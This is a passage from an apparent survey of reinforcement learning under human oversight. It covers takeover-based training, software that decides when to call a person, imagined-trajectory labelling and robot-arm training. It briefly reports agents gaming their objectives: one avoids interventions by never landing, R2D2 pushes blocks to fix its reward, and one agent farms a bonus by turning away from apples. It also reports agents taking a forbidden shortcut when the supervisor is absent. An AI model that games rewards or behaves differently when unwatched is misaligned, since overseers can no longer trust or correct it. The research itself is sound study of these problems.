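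Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on harm during training. Suppose that in every state, the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε. Then

expected failures ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where later failures count for less, as later rewards do, and K is the size of the largest set of actions the switch accepts in any state. K cannot exceed 1/η, because the expert's probabilities add up to 1. With γ at 0.99, η at 0.5 and an expert that fails once in a million steps, the bound is at most about 0.02. The same formula for the expert driving alone gives 0.0001, so the guarantee allows the agent to multiply the risk by about 200. The expert must also be this reliable in every state, including a skid that the agent has caused.

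EGPO needs an expert driver before training starts. Its expert was a program that had already learned to drive by trial and error, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. A person could not directly replace that program, because people can't state how likely they would be to choose each possible action.

HACO, the human-AI copilot method of Li and colleagues, lets a real person decide when to take over by moving the steering wheel or pressing a pedal. It uses no task reward. In each state where the person takes over, the software raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the agent's rejected action. While the person lets the agent drive, the agent can explore and gets credit for varying its actions.

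HACO also charges the agent for causing a takeover. An action has two parts, steering and pedal, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The charge depends on the angle between the agent's arrow and the human's:

cost = 1 − cos(angle)

The penalty is 2 if the agent accelerates fully while the human brakes, and 0 if it acts in the same direction as the human. The agent is penalized only on the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues chose this over a fixed penalty because people react late. By the time the person grabs the wheel, the agent may already be steering out of danger, and a fixed penalty would punish it for doing so. The fixed penalty also gave worse results in their tests. But the cosine between the two actions ignores their strength, so an agent that brakes gently when the person brakes hard receives no penalty.

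The penalty was necessary. Without it, the agent learned only from the values derived from human actions and did badly once the human was gone, because those values reflected the human and agent driving together.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this further. Its method, PVP, pushes the value of each human action towards +1 and the value of each rejected action towards −1. It then spreads these values back to earlier moves with the usual Q-learning update and a reward of zero. With a discount of 0.9, a move that leads to a takeover state is worth 0.9 if the agent would now copy the human there, and −0.9 if it would repeat the rejected action. People used several control devices to train agents this way, including agents that drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

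With this arithmetic, the only positive labels are in places where the person took over, so an agent that has learned the human's response may come to value approaching a dangerous spot.

| | EGPO | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Trained policy | Person | Person |
| Human or expert action | Raises its value | Raises its value | Sets its value near +1 |
| Agent's rejected action | Lowers its value | Lowers its value | Sets its value near −1 |
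| Fact of intervening | Penalty above a set limit | Cost based on the angle between the two actions | No separate cost; the −1 spreads to earlier moves |
| Task reward | Yes | No | No |

### When the correction itself is wrong

The main objection to all three methods is that they assume the supervisor's action is worth copying. Xue, An and Yan point out in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that a person may not know the task or the controls, may be tired, or may be working over a slow network connection. The people in the *Q-OIL* experiments often did no better than the robots they were correcting.

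RLIF (2024) avoids the problem by learning from the person's decision to step in rather than from the correction. The agent's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and everything else gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to avoid takeovers. Suppose a driver takes over before a bend and oversteers into the next lane. HG-DAgger would train the agent to oversteer too, while RLIF would train it to approach the bend differently. The person needs to recognise trouble but not to be good at getting out of it, and the agent can become better than the person.

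Xue and colleagues compared RLIF with DAgger on simulated walking and running robots, using trained policies of low, medium and high skill in place of human supervisors. They then tested the agents without a supervisor and scored them on a scale where about 100 matches a strong reference policy. In a one-legged hopping task where the low-skill supervisor performed at about 20 per cent of the reference level, DAgger's agent scored 20 and RLIF's scored 89.

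On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, RLIF scored 12 to 21, compared with 18 to 53 for DAgger. The simulated supervisor stepped in whenever it estimated that its own action was better than the agent's, and on this robot those estimates were often wrong. RLIF can tolerate bad corrections, but it still depends on the supervisor stepping in at the right times. Its successes may also overstate how well it would work with people, because a supervisor that compares estimated values passes on information about the true reward that a person might not be able to supply.

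### Letting software decide when to call the person

In agent-gated methods, software monitors the agent and hands control to the person only when it detects a problem. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the agent and hands over control when they disagree by more than a set amount. ThriftyDAgger also estimates the agent's chance of reaching its goal and hands over control when that chance falls too low. Another approach, which Xue and colleagues call failure detection, trains a classifier on the moments when people stepped in.

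Xue and colleagues show two of these methods failing on a single drive. When the car was heading in a dangerous direction, the uncertainty method gave a low probability of calling for help. Disagreement among the copies depends on how complicated the scene looks, and it can fade after a few visits to a dangerous place even if the agent has not learned to drive there safely. The classifier gave a high probability at another point, where the car was safe, probably because the people it imitated had been too cautious near danger.

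Their own method, AGSA, trains a gating agent whose only choice is whether to call the person. It works in four steps:

1. The gating agent compares the long-term value of calling with the value of letting the learning agent continue, and calls if calling looks better.
2. The person says whether the situation deserved a call and then takes control for a few steps, four in most of the experiments.
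3. The person says whether this takeover went better than the previous one. The software uses these comparisons to learn a reward for the gating agent.
4. The learning agent gets −1 for its last action before the call and 0 for its other actions. As in RLIF, it doesn't copy the person.

The design assumes that people are better at judging driving than at driving. A tired driver may brake late but can still recognise afterwards that the braking was late. The first judgement is limited because the person gives it only after a call. The gating agent can learn from it that a call was unnecessary, but it gets no such feedback when it misses a danger.

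With simulated supervisors, AGSA scored between 83 and 129 in all nine combinations of robot and skill level, including 83 to 90 on HalfCheetah, where RLIF had failed. The low-skill supervisors were bad at controlling the robots, but their comparisons were generated from the true reward, so these results don't show what happens when supervisors also judge badly. When each takeover lasted ten steps instead of four, the average score in the hopping task fell from 94 to 31.

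Xue and colleagues then trained driving agents with real people. The participants were students who could use keyboard controls but knew little or nothing about the simulator. To imitate remote driving, they added random delays and sometimes sped up the simulation. In the table, a safety violation is a collision or leaving the road, and human steps include watching as well as driving. The last column gives the share of test drives on new roads that the agent completed alone. BCVA, like ThriftyDAgger, calls the person when the agent seems unlikely to reach its goal. GAIL lets the agent drive unsupervised while it learns to imitate recorded human drives.

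| Method | Who decides on a takeover | Violations in training | Human steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No takeovers | None, the agent does not drive | 30,000 | 7% |
| GAIL | No takeovers | 25,900 | 30,000 | 0% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Software | 55 | 17,300 | 0% |
| Failure detection | Software | 66 | 9,400 | 0% |
| BCVA | Software | 74 | 12,900 | 6% |
| PVP | Person | 64 | 20,000 | 17% |
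| RLIF | Person | 63 | 20,000 | 19% |
| AGSA | Software | 51 | 7,900 | 40% |

AGSA had the fewest violations and the highest success rate, and it took about 60 per cent less human time than PVP or RLIF. But none of the methods came close to preventing all harm. People watched every step of PVP and RLIF training, and the cars still had more than 60 violations in 20,000 steps. The added delays must account for some of these, though real remote operators would face delays too.

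GAIL's violation count is so high partly because it trained for 2 million steps. Its violation rate per step was only about five times AGSA's. AGSA had fewer violations mostly because it needed one-hundredth as many steps to train the agent.

The AGSA agent was also unsafe after training. It failed on 60 per cent of the test drives and had 5.8 violations per drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF. It earned more reward per drive than RLIF, probably because it got further, and reward per violation was about the same for the two agents, at 46 and 43. The comparison comes from AGSA's developers, averages only three training runs per method and uses the kind of human error that AGSA is meant to handle. PVP might do much better with an experienced driver and no delay.

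The participants found AGSA easier to work with. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the concentration it required at 1.6, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. They rated their stress at 2.0 with AGSA, 3.5 with PVP and 4.3 with RLIF. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower stress partly to participants no longer being directly responsible for safety violations. That responsibility passed to the gating agent, and if it failed to call a participant, nobody was watching who could step in.

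### Avoiding takeovers is not the same as doing the task

Methods like RLIF and AGSA train the agent to avoid interventions. Pronovost and colleagues ask how much of a task this can teach. Among the policies that cause the fewest possible interventions, they compare the true reward of the best and the worst. If the gap is small, an agent that avoids interventions must also do the task well, but if it is large, the agent can avoid them and still do the task badly.

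The size of the gap depends on when the overseer steps in. Objecting to every departure from the best policy leaves the agent only that policy to choose from, while objecting only to one dangerous action in one situation leaves it a great many. An overseer who steps in only to prevent catastrophes therefore gives the agent very little information about the task.

In one experiment, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad, and a simple rule stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

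Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, which starts from a policy that already knows something about the task, for example one that has copied human demonstrations. The agent then maximises the expected discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)

where φ is the probability that the overseer steps in, D measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀, and ω sets the weight of this second term. The interventions tell the agent what to stop doing, and the starting policy guides everything else. In the landing task, RIFT learned to land. It did so even when the rule forbade descents that an expert would have made. It came down more slowly than the expert, and if it missed the pad, it circled back for another attempt.

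The researchers also tested unreliable overseers, again on the landing task. Each overseer was a program that could only stop the craft. After training, the researchers tested the agents without it.

| Overseer's flaw | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| None (delay tests) | 62% | 99% |
| Stops the craft 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops the craft 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Fails to respond on 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
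| Gives a needless stop in about 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |

RIFT's success rates do not measure safety during training. If the overseer stops the craft 32 steps late, it may already have crashed. An overseer who misses 99 per cent of the dangerous steps may still teach the agent to land, because repeated training eventually supplies enough examples. But each missed step lets the agent take a dangerous action during training.

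RIFT agents can also fail where the overseer's rule has gaps. Some crashed into the ground when the rule covered only the craft's horizontal motion. The starting policy also matters. A policy that had learned only to avoid interventions succeeded almost half the time, and further training with RIFT made little difference. The method therefore moves some of the human work to the beginning, when someone has to supply demonstrations. Training then ran for 2.5 million steps, 125 times as many as the students supervised in the driving study.

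Recording an emergency stop in the software as the true end of the task can undo the benefit, because the agent then loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. In one test, this alone made the agent put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed, even though the stops carried no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues recommend recording a stop as an interruption, so that the agent's estimates still include what could have happened next.

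### Combining corrections with an imperfect reward

A reward function can supply the missing information about the task, even if it is only roughly right. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, expect the errors in an imperfect reward to differ from those in a person's corrections, so each can make up for some of the other's errors. Their method, ICoPro, repeats three steps. First, the agent acts on its own, and a person reviews short recordings and may suggest better actions than the ones it took. The software then adjusts the agent's action values until the suggested actions score higher than the alternatives by a fixed margin. Finally, the agent trains on the imperfect reward while the software keeps enforcing that margin. In this step, the agent's own earlier choices serve as labels wherever the person gave none.

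In most experiments, a trained policy supplied the corrections, on at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps. The table gives average Atari scores with the larger of two sets of corrections.

| Game | The labeller's own score | Reward only | Corrections only | Both (ICoPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |

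Using both was clearly better in these games, and in Seaquest the agent outscored its labeller. In Alien, however, an agent that only copied the corrections did as well as ICoPro. A version of PVP that Jiang and colleagues adapted to this setting did poorly, scoring 8 in Boxing. They attribute this to its fixed targets of +1 and −1, which cannot adjust to games with different reward scales.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the corrections with random actions. ICoPro still performed well when fewer than a quarter were random. When half were random, its agent did significantly better than the labeller who had trained it.

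A small study with real people used 500 corrections. In Pong, ICoPro's agent scored 7.8 on average, while an agent that only copied the corrections scored −11.3. On a simulated highway, ICoPro's car was fast and could overtake, but it crashed in 22 per cent of episodes. The car trained by copying alone was slightly slower and crashed in 41 per cent.

ICoPro can improve decisions with little human work, but its corrections come after the agent has acted, so they don't prevent harm during training.

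### Withdrawing the supervisor gradually

Most of these agents face a sudden change when training ends and the supervisor leaves. Zhang, Balkcom and Li studied a gradual handover. Their robot carries out a weighted average of two actions:

executed action = k × supervisor's action + (1 − k) × agent's action

The weight k starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. In the paper's main experiments on the landing task, k fell by 6 per cent every four episodes, so the supervisor had less than 1 per cent of the control after 300 episodes.

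Each cut in k, the supervisor's share of control, changes the robot's behaviour even if neither policy has changed. Suppose the supervisor steers 10 degrees to the right and the agent steers 20. The robot turns 15 degrees when k is 0.5, but 16 degrees when k drops to 0.4. To prevent such jumps, Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the pioneer, for the next value of k, and it replaces the agent's network when k changes. In this example, the pioneer would learn to steer about 18.3 degrees, which keeps the result at 15. Without the pioneer, performance fell sharply once k dropped below 0.47. With it, average performance stayed at the level of a successful landing, although the craft still crashed occasionally.

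The agent can also improve on a weak supervisor. Over 300 episodes, a poor supervisor working alone crashed 54 times and landed successfully 30 times. Together with the agent, it crashed 23 times and landed successfully 37 times. In a pendulum-balancing task, however, a poor supervisor led to only a slight improvement, probably because it spent too much time in positions that a good policy would rarely visit.

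The supervisors were policies that had trained for 1,000 or 1,500 episodes without protection, and the crash counts exclude that training. A person would find the role hard to fill because the method needs a supervisor's action at every step until the weight is close to zero. Averaging can also create a danger that neither policy would cause alone. If the supervisor steers left around an obstacle and the agent steers right, the averaged action steers straight into it.

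## Experiments that teach an agent about danger before it acts

An overseer who blocks actions or takes the wheel has to recognise danger as it arises, and reacting too late can cause a crash. Some researchers instead ask people to judge what the agent might do before it acts. The person may judge a single proposed action or a short video of possible events generated by a neural network. Nobody is hurt if the video shows a crash, and the person can replay it.

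### Judging a move before or after the agent makes it

A small experiment in *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) shows how much the timing of a judgement matters. The agent learns from a "parent" in two ways. In unfamiliar surroundings it pauses, proposes two actions and waits for the parent to choose one or reject both. Elsewhere it acts freely, records short clips of its behaviour, and later asks the parent which of two it prefers. Both kinds of answer train the policy directly to predict the parent's choices, so the agent doesn't need to try a rejected action to find out how bad it is.

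The probability that the agent pauses to ask is pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. It always asks the first time. After ten requests, it still asks 90 per cent of the time if p is 0.99, but only 0.1 per cent of the time if p is 0.5.

Frye and Feige tested this on a grid where stepping into water kills the agent. They trained each agent 1,000 times until it had learned the best route, so the methods differ only in what happened during training.

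| Method | Deaths in training | Answers before acting | Answers about recorded clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded clips only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Both, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Both, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agent that learned only from clips died 47 times and the most cautious agent less than once on average, although each needed about 50 answers. A clip can show a fatal step only after the agent has taken it. The parent in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake, so the figures show what perfect answers can achieve.

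The agent shows the parent longer clips as it learns, which lets it become better than the parent it copies. Once it has mastered one-move clips, it presents two-move clips and picks the last move with the policy it already has, so the comparison tests only the first move. The parent has to recognise a better result but doesn't need to understand the strategy behind it. In a garden task, the parent's own route watered about two plants per episode. After 1,000 answers at each clip length from one to four, the agent came close to the score of ordinary reinforcement learning, which was above five. Giving 4,000 answers for one small garden would be a lot of work for a real person.

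The same method did well on the absent-supervisor grid, where Leike and colleagues' agents had learned to take a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent. After 50 answers with the supervisor present, Frye and Feige's agent never took the shortcut in 100 trials without the supervisor. In four of those trials it walked into a wall instead, because the grid looked different without the supervisor.

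In a richer environment, a person cannot tell from a motor command whether the result will be dangerous. Frye and Feige suggest showing the person a video of each proposed action's predicted outcome, which requires a model that can make these predictions.

### ReQueST: labelling behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method around such forecasts. The hybrid agent of Prakash and colleagues also learned a model of its environment, but it still relied on a live blocker while it trained in the real one. In ReQueST, the agent doesn't act at all until people have finished teaching it:

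1. A neural network learns from recordings how the environment responds to actions.
2. The software uses this network to compose hypothetical trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions that never took place.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
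4. The agent plans. It tries out sequences of actions in the learned environment, carries out the beginning of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

Random trajectories would mostly waste the person's time, so the software searches for informative ones. It looks for trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and for ones unlike any the person has labelled. It also looks for the highest predicted reward, which exposes places that the reward model wrongly rates as good before the agent can exploit the error. Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward supply examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings. In each case the software maximises

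J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J scores the trajectory τ on one of these four criteria and p is its probability according to the learned model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic. If λ is zero, the software can depict almost anything.

The reward model weights the value of each of the three labels by its probability and adds the results. In one task, a good step is worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 80 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe is therefore worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent does better to take a neutral step.

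In that task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and the agent avoided the trap and reached the goal. Agents that learned from labels on real trajectories had not encountered the trap in training. In the test, they fell into it 75 per cent of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST also earned more reward than these methods in Car Racing, a video game seen from above. But when the navigation test started in the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

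These results provide little evidence about whether the whole process is safe. A program supplied all the labels. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues hand-coded the laws of motion and let the queries jump to any position, so the agent could "imagine" the trap without any recording of it. The Car Racing recordings came from random driving, which would cause crashes on a real road.

### Real people in a three-dimensional world

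Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with human data and a first-person camera view. The team, mostly at DeepMind, built an arena with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but never fall. They produced 15,000 recordings with about 10 million frames. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging 700 imagined clips. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how good the situation was at every moment, from −1 near the edge to 1 beside an apple.

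The ReQueST process caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and contractors' mistakes caused all of the falls in ReQueST. R2D2 fell more than 900 times during training even in its best case. It learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two, so the safer training produced an agent that completed about a third less of the task. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its test episodes.

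Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, including the human judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. It learned to avoid the edge because the contractor had penalised going near it, so nobody needed to record a fall.

In another version, the distance between two red blocks determines R2D2's reward, and touching the blocks counts as unsafe. R2D2 learned to push them apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and it hardly ate any apples. ReQueST's reward came from the contractor's curves, so it gained nothing by pushing the blocks. ReQueST was the only agent that could do the task. It still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version, mainly in the smaller arenas where the blocks were hard to avoid.

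A hand-written reward partly caused the missing apple in the first version. The curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand next to one forever. The researchers added a bonus for a sudden drop in predicted reward, which normally means the agent has eaten the apple. But the agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and looking back to do it again.

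### What a reason adds to a preference

ReQueST prevents harm during training but has no special mechanism for keeping the agent safe afterwards. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) try to add one by asking people for the reason behind each preference.

When a person compares two clips, the reward model gives each clip a total reward, R₁ and R₂, and the software converts these into a probability:

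P(first clip preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Training moves this probability towards a label, which is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and 0.5 if they judged it a tie. With these labels, preferring a car that got slightly further counts as much as preferring one that stayed out of danger.

A justification changes the strength of the label. The person first says whether each clip is safe. If only the first clip is safe, the label is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first for another reason, such as speed, the label is 0.75. The reward model matches a label of 0.75 once R₁ exceeds R₂ by about 1.1 (ln 3). No finite gap matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's reward down.

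Kazantzidis and colleagues present this priority for safety as a theorem, but their argument shows only that safety answers affect the reward model more strongly while its predictions are uncertain. It does not guarantee that the trained agent will avoid a particular hazard. If both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5, which does not mark either as bad.

Their method, DROPJ, also replaces ReQueST's search for informative clips, which took over three minutes per clip on their computer. A person instead plays the game inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes driving off the road on purpose, and the software cuts clips from this play. The table shows how much feedback each method's best model needed in Car Racing. DROS and DROPe are versions of DROPJ that isolate the effects of the play and of the reasons.

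| Method | Source of the clips | What the person gives | Answers | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Software search | Good, neutral or unsafe | 3,675 | 102 minutes |
| DROS | A person's play | Good, neutral or unsafe | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| DROPe | A person's play | Preference or tie | 500 | 62 minutes |
| DROPJ | A person's play | Preference or tie, with a reason | 500 | 66 minutes |

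These four agents did not drive during training, so they spent no time on the grass. DRQV2, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that received the game's true reward, spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached an average score of about 2,800.

In the tests after training, DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than DROPe but scored significantly lower because it slowed down for bends. When a second person supplied the answers, DROPJ averaged 2,086 and stayed off the grass in all ten test drives. That average was about a quarter below DRQV2's score, although DRQV2 sometimes touched the grass.

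A harder version of the game adds potholes and other cars, and each hazard has its own label strength. Kazantzidis and colleagues could shift the balance between hazards but couldn't easily reduce all of them at once. When grass counted slightly more than potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and when potholes counted more, it swerved onto the grass to avoid them. Making collisions with cars count less also increased pothole hits, because the collisions pushed the car into potholes.

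### Where the starting data comes from

DROPJ's record of no violations covers only the agent, not the people who made the starting recordings. The researchers played 600 episodes of Car Racing, or 800 with potholes and other cars, and sometimes drove unsafely on purpose so that the learned simulator could show the consequences. For a physical machine, they suggest using records of past accidents or staging mild ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier.

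Rahtz and colleagues point out that recording people at their existing jobs would add no harm. But those people may never encounter the situations the agent needs to know about, and asking them to explore more widely creates new risks. In helicopter flight, for instance, only a few experts could explore safely.

This preparation also accounts for most of the human work. In the apple task, exploring took 16 times as long as judging the clips, and the contractors found it extremely monotonous. If an episode of Car Racing takes about 30 seconds, as it did in the learned simulator, the 600 starting episodes took about five hours, while answering took 66 minutes. Developers can reuse the recordings for other tasks in the same environment.

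### When the learned environment is wrong

An agent that plans in a learned environment can come to harm in the real one if the model predicts wrongly. For example, if the model shows open floor where there is a block, a plan to cross that spot looks safe. In the apple arena, the model invented blocks in arbitrary places when the agent could not see the real ones at the start, so the researchers always started the agent facing them. Over long sequences, scenes sometimes became a jumble of colours. Training on more recordings helped, but the improvement levelled off at around 100,000, and the model trained on that many still had these faults.

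The model was also too inaccurate for testing agents, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" arena. Their count of training falls includes only the contractors' mistakes, not any falls in these trial runs. A team with a physical robot would have to risk such falls or find another way to choose the settings.

Some dangers have no safe intermediate stage that a model can learn from. The ReQueST agent avoided the cliff because people could film the ground near the edge and label it as bad. But a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment its grip opens. For such cases, Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain ones.

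Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how safely DROPJ could drive with a poor simulator. When the simulator was trained on 25 recordings instead of 600, it could barely draw a bend, but DROPJ drove only slightly worse. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass reduced performance only a little, but changing both reduced it a lot, probably because the reward model had learned to tell safe ground from unsafe by colour.

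*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a learned video model to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It classes this approach among those that prevent real-world violations, but the approach can prevent only violations that the video model can predict.

### Whether people can judge imagined scenes

People can label a danger only if they can recognise it on the screen. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues found that the search produced incomprehensible scenes even with a high λ, so they started each clip from a real frame and restricted what could follow. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractor to draw a value of zero whenever a clip was too blurred to follow, so a danger hidden by the blur would have counted as neutral.

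DROPJ lets people skip unclear clips. Of 600 pairs that two people reviewed, both skipped 172, some because of the simulator's errors and others because the right answer was debatable. When both gave an answer, they disagreed on 2 per cent of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the rest.

The answers about unsafe clips also matter most. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60 per cent of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, DROPJ scored slightly lower but still stayed almost entirely off the grass. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips instead, its performance broke down once the error rate passed 15 per cent.

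A clip may also end before the harm occurs. DROPJ's clips last 20 steps, and some showed a car heading for an obstacle without reaching it. People rated these clips poorly, but the software recorded the weaker, non-safety reason because nothing had gone wrong yet. This may explain why weakening the non-safety label did not clearly improve safety on the track with other cars, although it had helped when grass was the only hazard.

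## Experiments on physical robots

On a physical robot, a wrong movement can bend a connector, damage the arm or injure someone nearby. Robots also have to learn from far fewer attempts than simulated agents. The simulated lander in Pronovost and colleagues' experiments trained for 2.5 million steps, while the robot arm in *UniIntervene++* needed 18,000 to 82,000 steps per task, or 29 to 131 minutes. After each attempt, a person or a programmed movement has to put the objects back. A person also stands by with a control device, usually a SpaceMouse, which is a knob that steers the arm in every direction.

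Nearly all the recent work uses one or two robot arms at a table for tasks such as plugging in a cable or folding a towel. The most likely harm is therefore damage to the parts, the gripper or the arm, although the operator is often within the robot's reach.

### HIL-SERL, the common starting point

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the system that most later methods build on or compare themselves with. It is called HIL-SERL, and training has four parts:

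1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A classifier learns to recognise success from the camera images and then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that someone else chose. Half of each training batch comes from human actions and half from the robot's practice sessions.
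4. The person watches and takes over when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it can't get out of. These corrections join the human half of the data as well as the practice half.

For most tasks, HIL-SERL also limits how much force the arm can apply. An impedance controller makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position, and the software limits how far away that target can be. If the spring pulls with 20 newtons per centimetre and the target is never more than half a centimetre away, the arm presses with at most about 10 newtons, whatever action the policy outputs. This protection doesn't depend on a person reacting in time. But the same limit applies to everything the arm touches, and a force suited to a memory card may be too much for something more fragile.

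The table shows selected results from 2024. The comparison policies learned by imitating people. For most tasks, they learned through HG-DAgger, with as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL received. For the last two tasks, they copied 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
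|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
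| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of the 12 tasks it was trained on separately, while imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent. A perfect score over 100 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Luo and colleagues did not vary the surroundings much or test the robots in unstructured places such as homes.

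The corrections mattered a great deal on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot never learned to fit the dashboard panel, and it inserted the memory card in only 48 per cent of trials. Luo and colleagues did not use corrections for the Jenga task because they considered live human feedback impractical there, and nobody could have stopped a dangerous swing of the whip either.

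They also warn operators against repeated long interventions that finish the task, especially early in training. These interventions lead the robot to overestimate its chance of success from states where it would fail alone, which can make training unstable. This advice can conflict with safety, since an operator worried about a collision has good reason to keep control until the danger has passed.

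The reward does not account for damage. A robot that forces a plug into its socket receives the full reward if the plug goes in. Excessive force reduces the reward only when it makes the task fail, for instance by tilting the memory card in the gripper.

### Becoming faster than the demonstrator

Luo and colleagues call the robots' speed superhuman, although their published times compare HIL-SERL only with policies that imitate people. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared robots with people directly on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. The robots finished in fewer steps than the average of 20 human demonstrations.

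Discounting explains much of this. GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and uses a discount factor of 0.97. At the start of an attempt, a success after 100 steps is worth about 0.5 and a success after 50 steps about 2.2, so training keeps favoring shortcuts after the robot has learned to complete the task. On the real robots, each step also subtracts 0.05 from the reward. An agent trained only to copy its demonstrator gets no reward for finishing faster.

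The same incentive can make a collision worse. An arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy when it hits something. Unless the designers limit its speed or penalise rough contact, the robot gets more reward for moving faster and no penalty for the added risk.

### When people step in at inconsistent moments

RLIF penalises the action just before a takeover, so it relies on people stepping in at sensible moments. To find out how consistent people's timing is, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, in which an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second covers 33 centimetres.

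The same action in the same situation will therefore sometimes bring a penalty and sometimes not. An ordinary Q-learning agent combines these cases into one average. GAINS, published in August 2026, keeps them apart and uses them to act cautiously:

1. The agent gets 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. In simulation, it also gets −1 for a safety violation.
2. For each action, two neural networks each estimate 25 points on the distribution of possible returns, from worst to best. The software drops the two highest of these 50 estimates when it calculates training targets, because networks tend to be too optimistic.
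3. Before each move, the policy suggests several actions. The software averages the returns in the lower part of each action's distribution and carries out the action with the highest average.

A threshold determines how much of the distribution counts. Suppose a robot can push a box quickly or slowly, and the networks estimate five equally likely returns for each push. The fast push has returns of −1, −1, 7, 8 and 9. It often works well, but the operator steps in two times out of five. The slow push has returns of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The five estimates for each push are at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of its distribution.

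| Threshold | Returns that count | Fast push | Slow push | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The lowest one | −1.0 | 3.0 | Slow |
| 0.5 | The lowest three | 1.7 | 3.7 | Slow |
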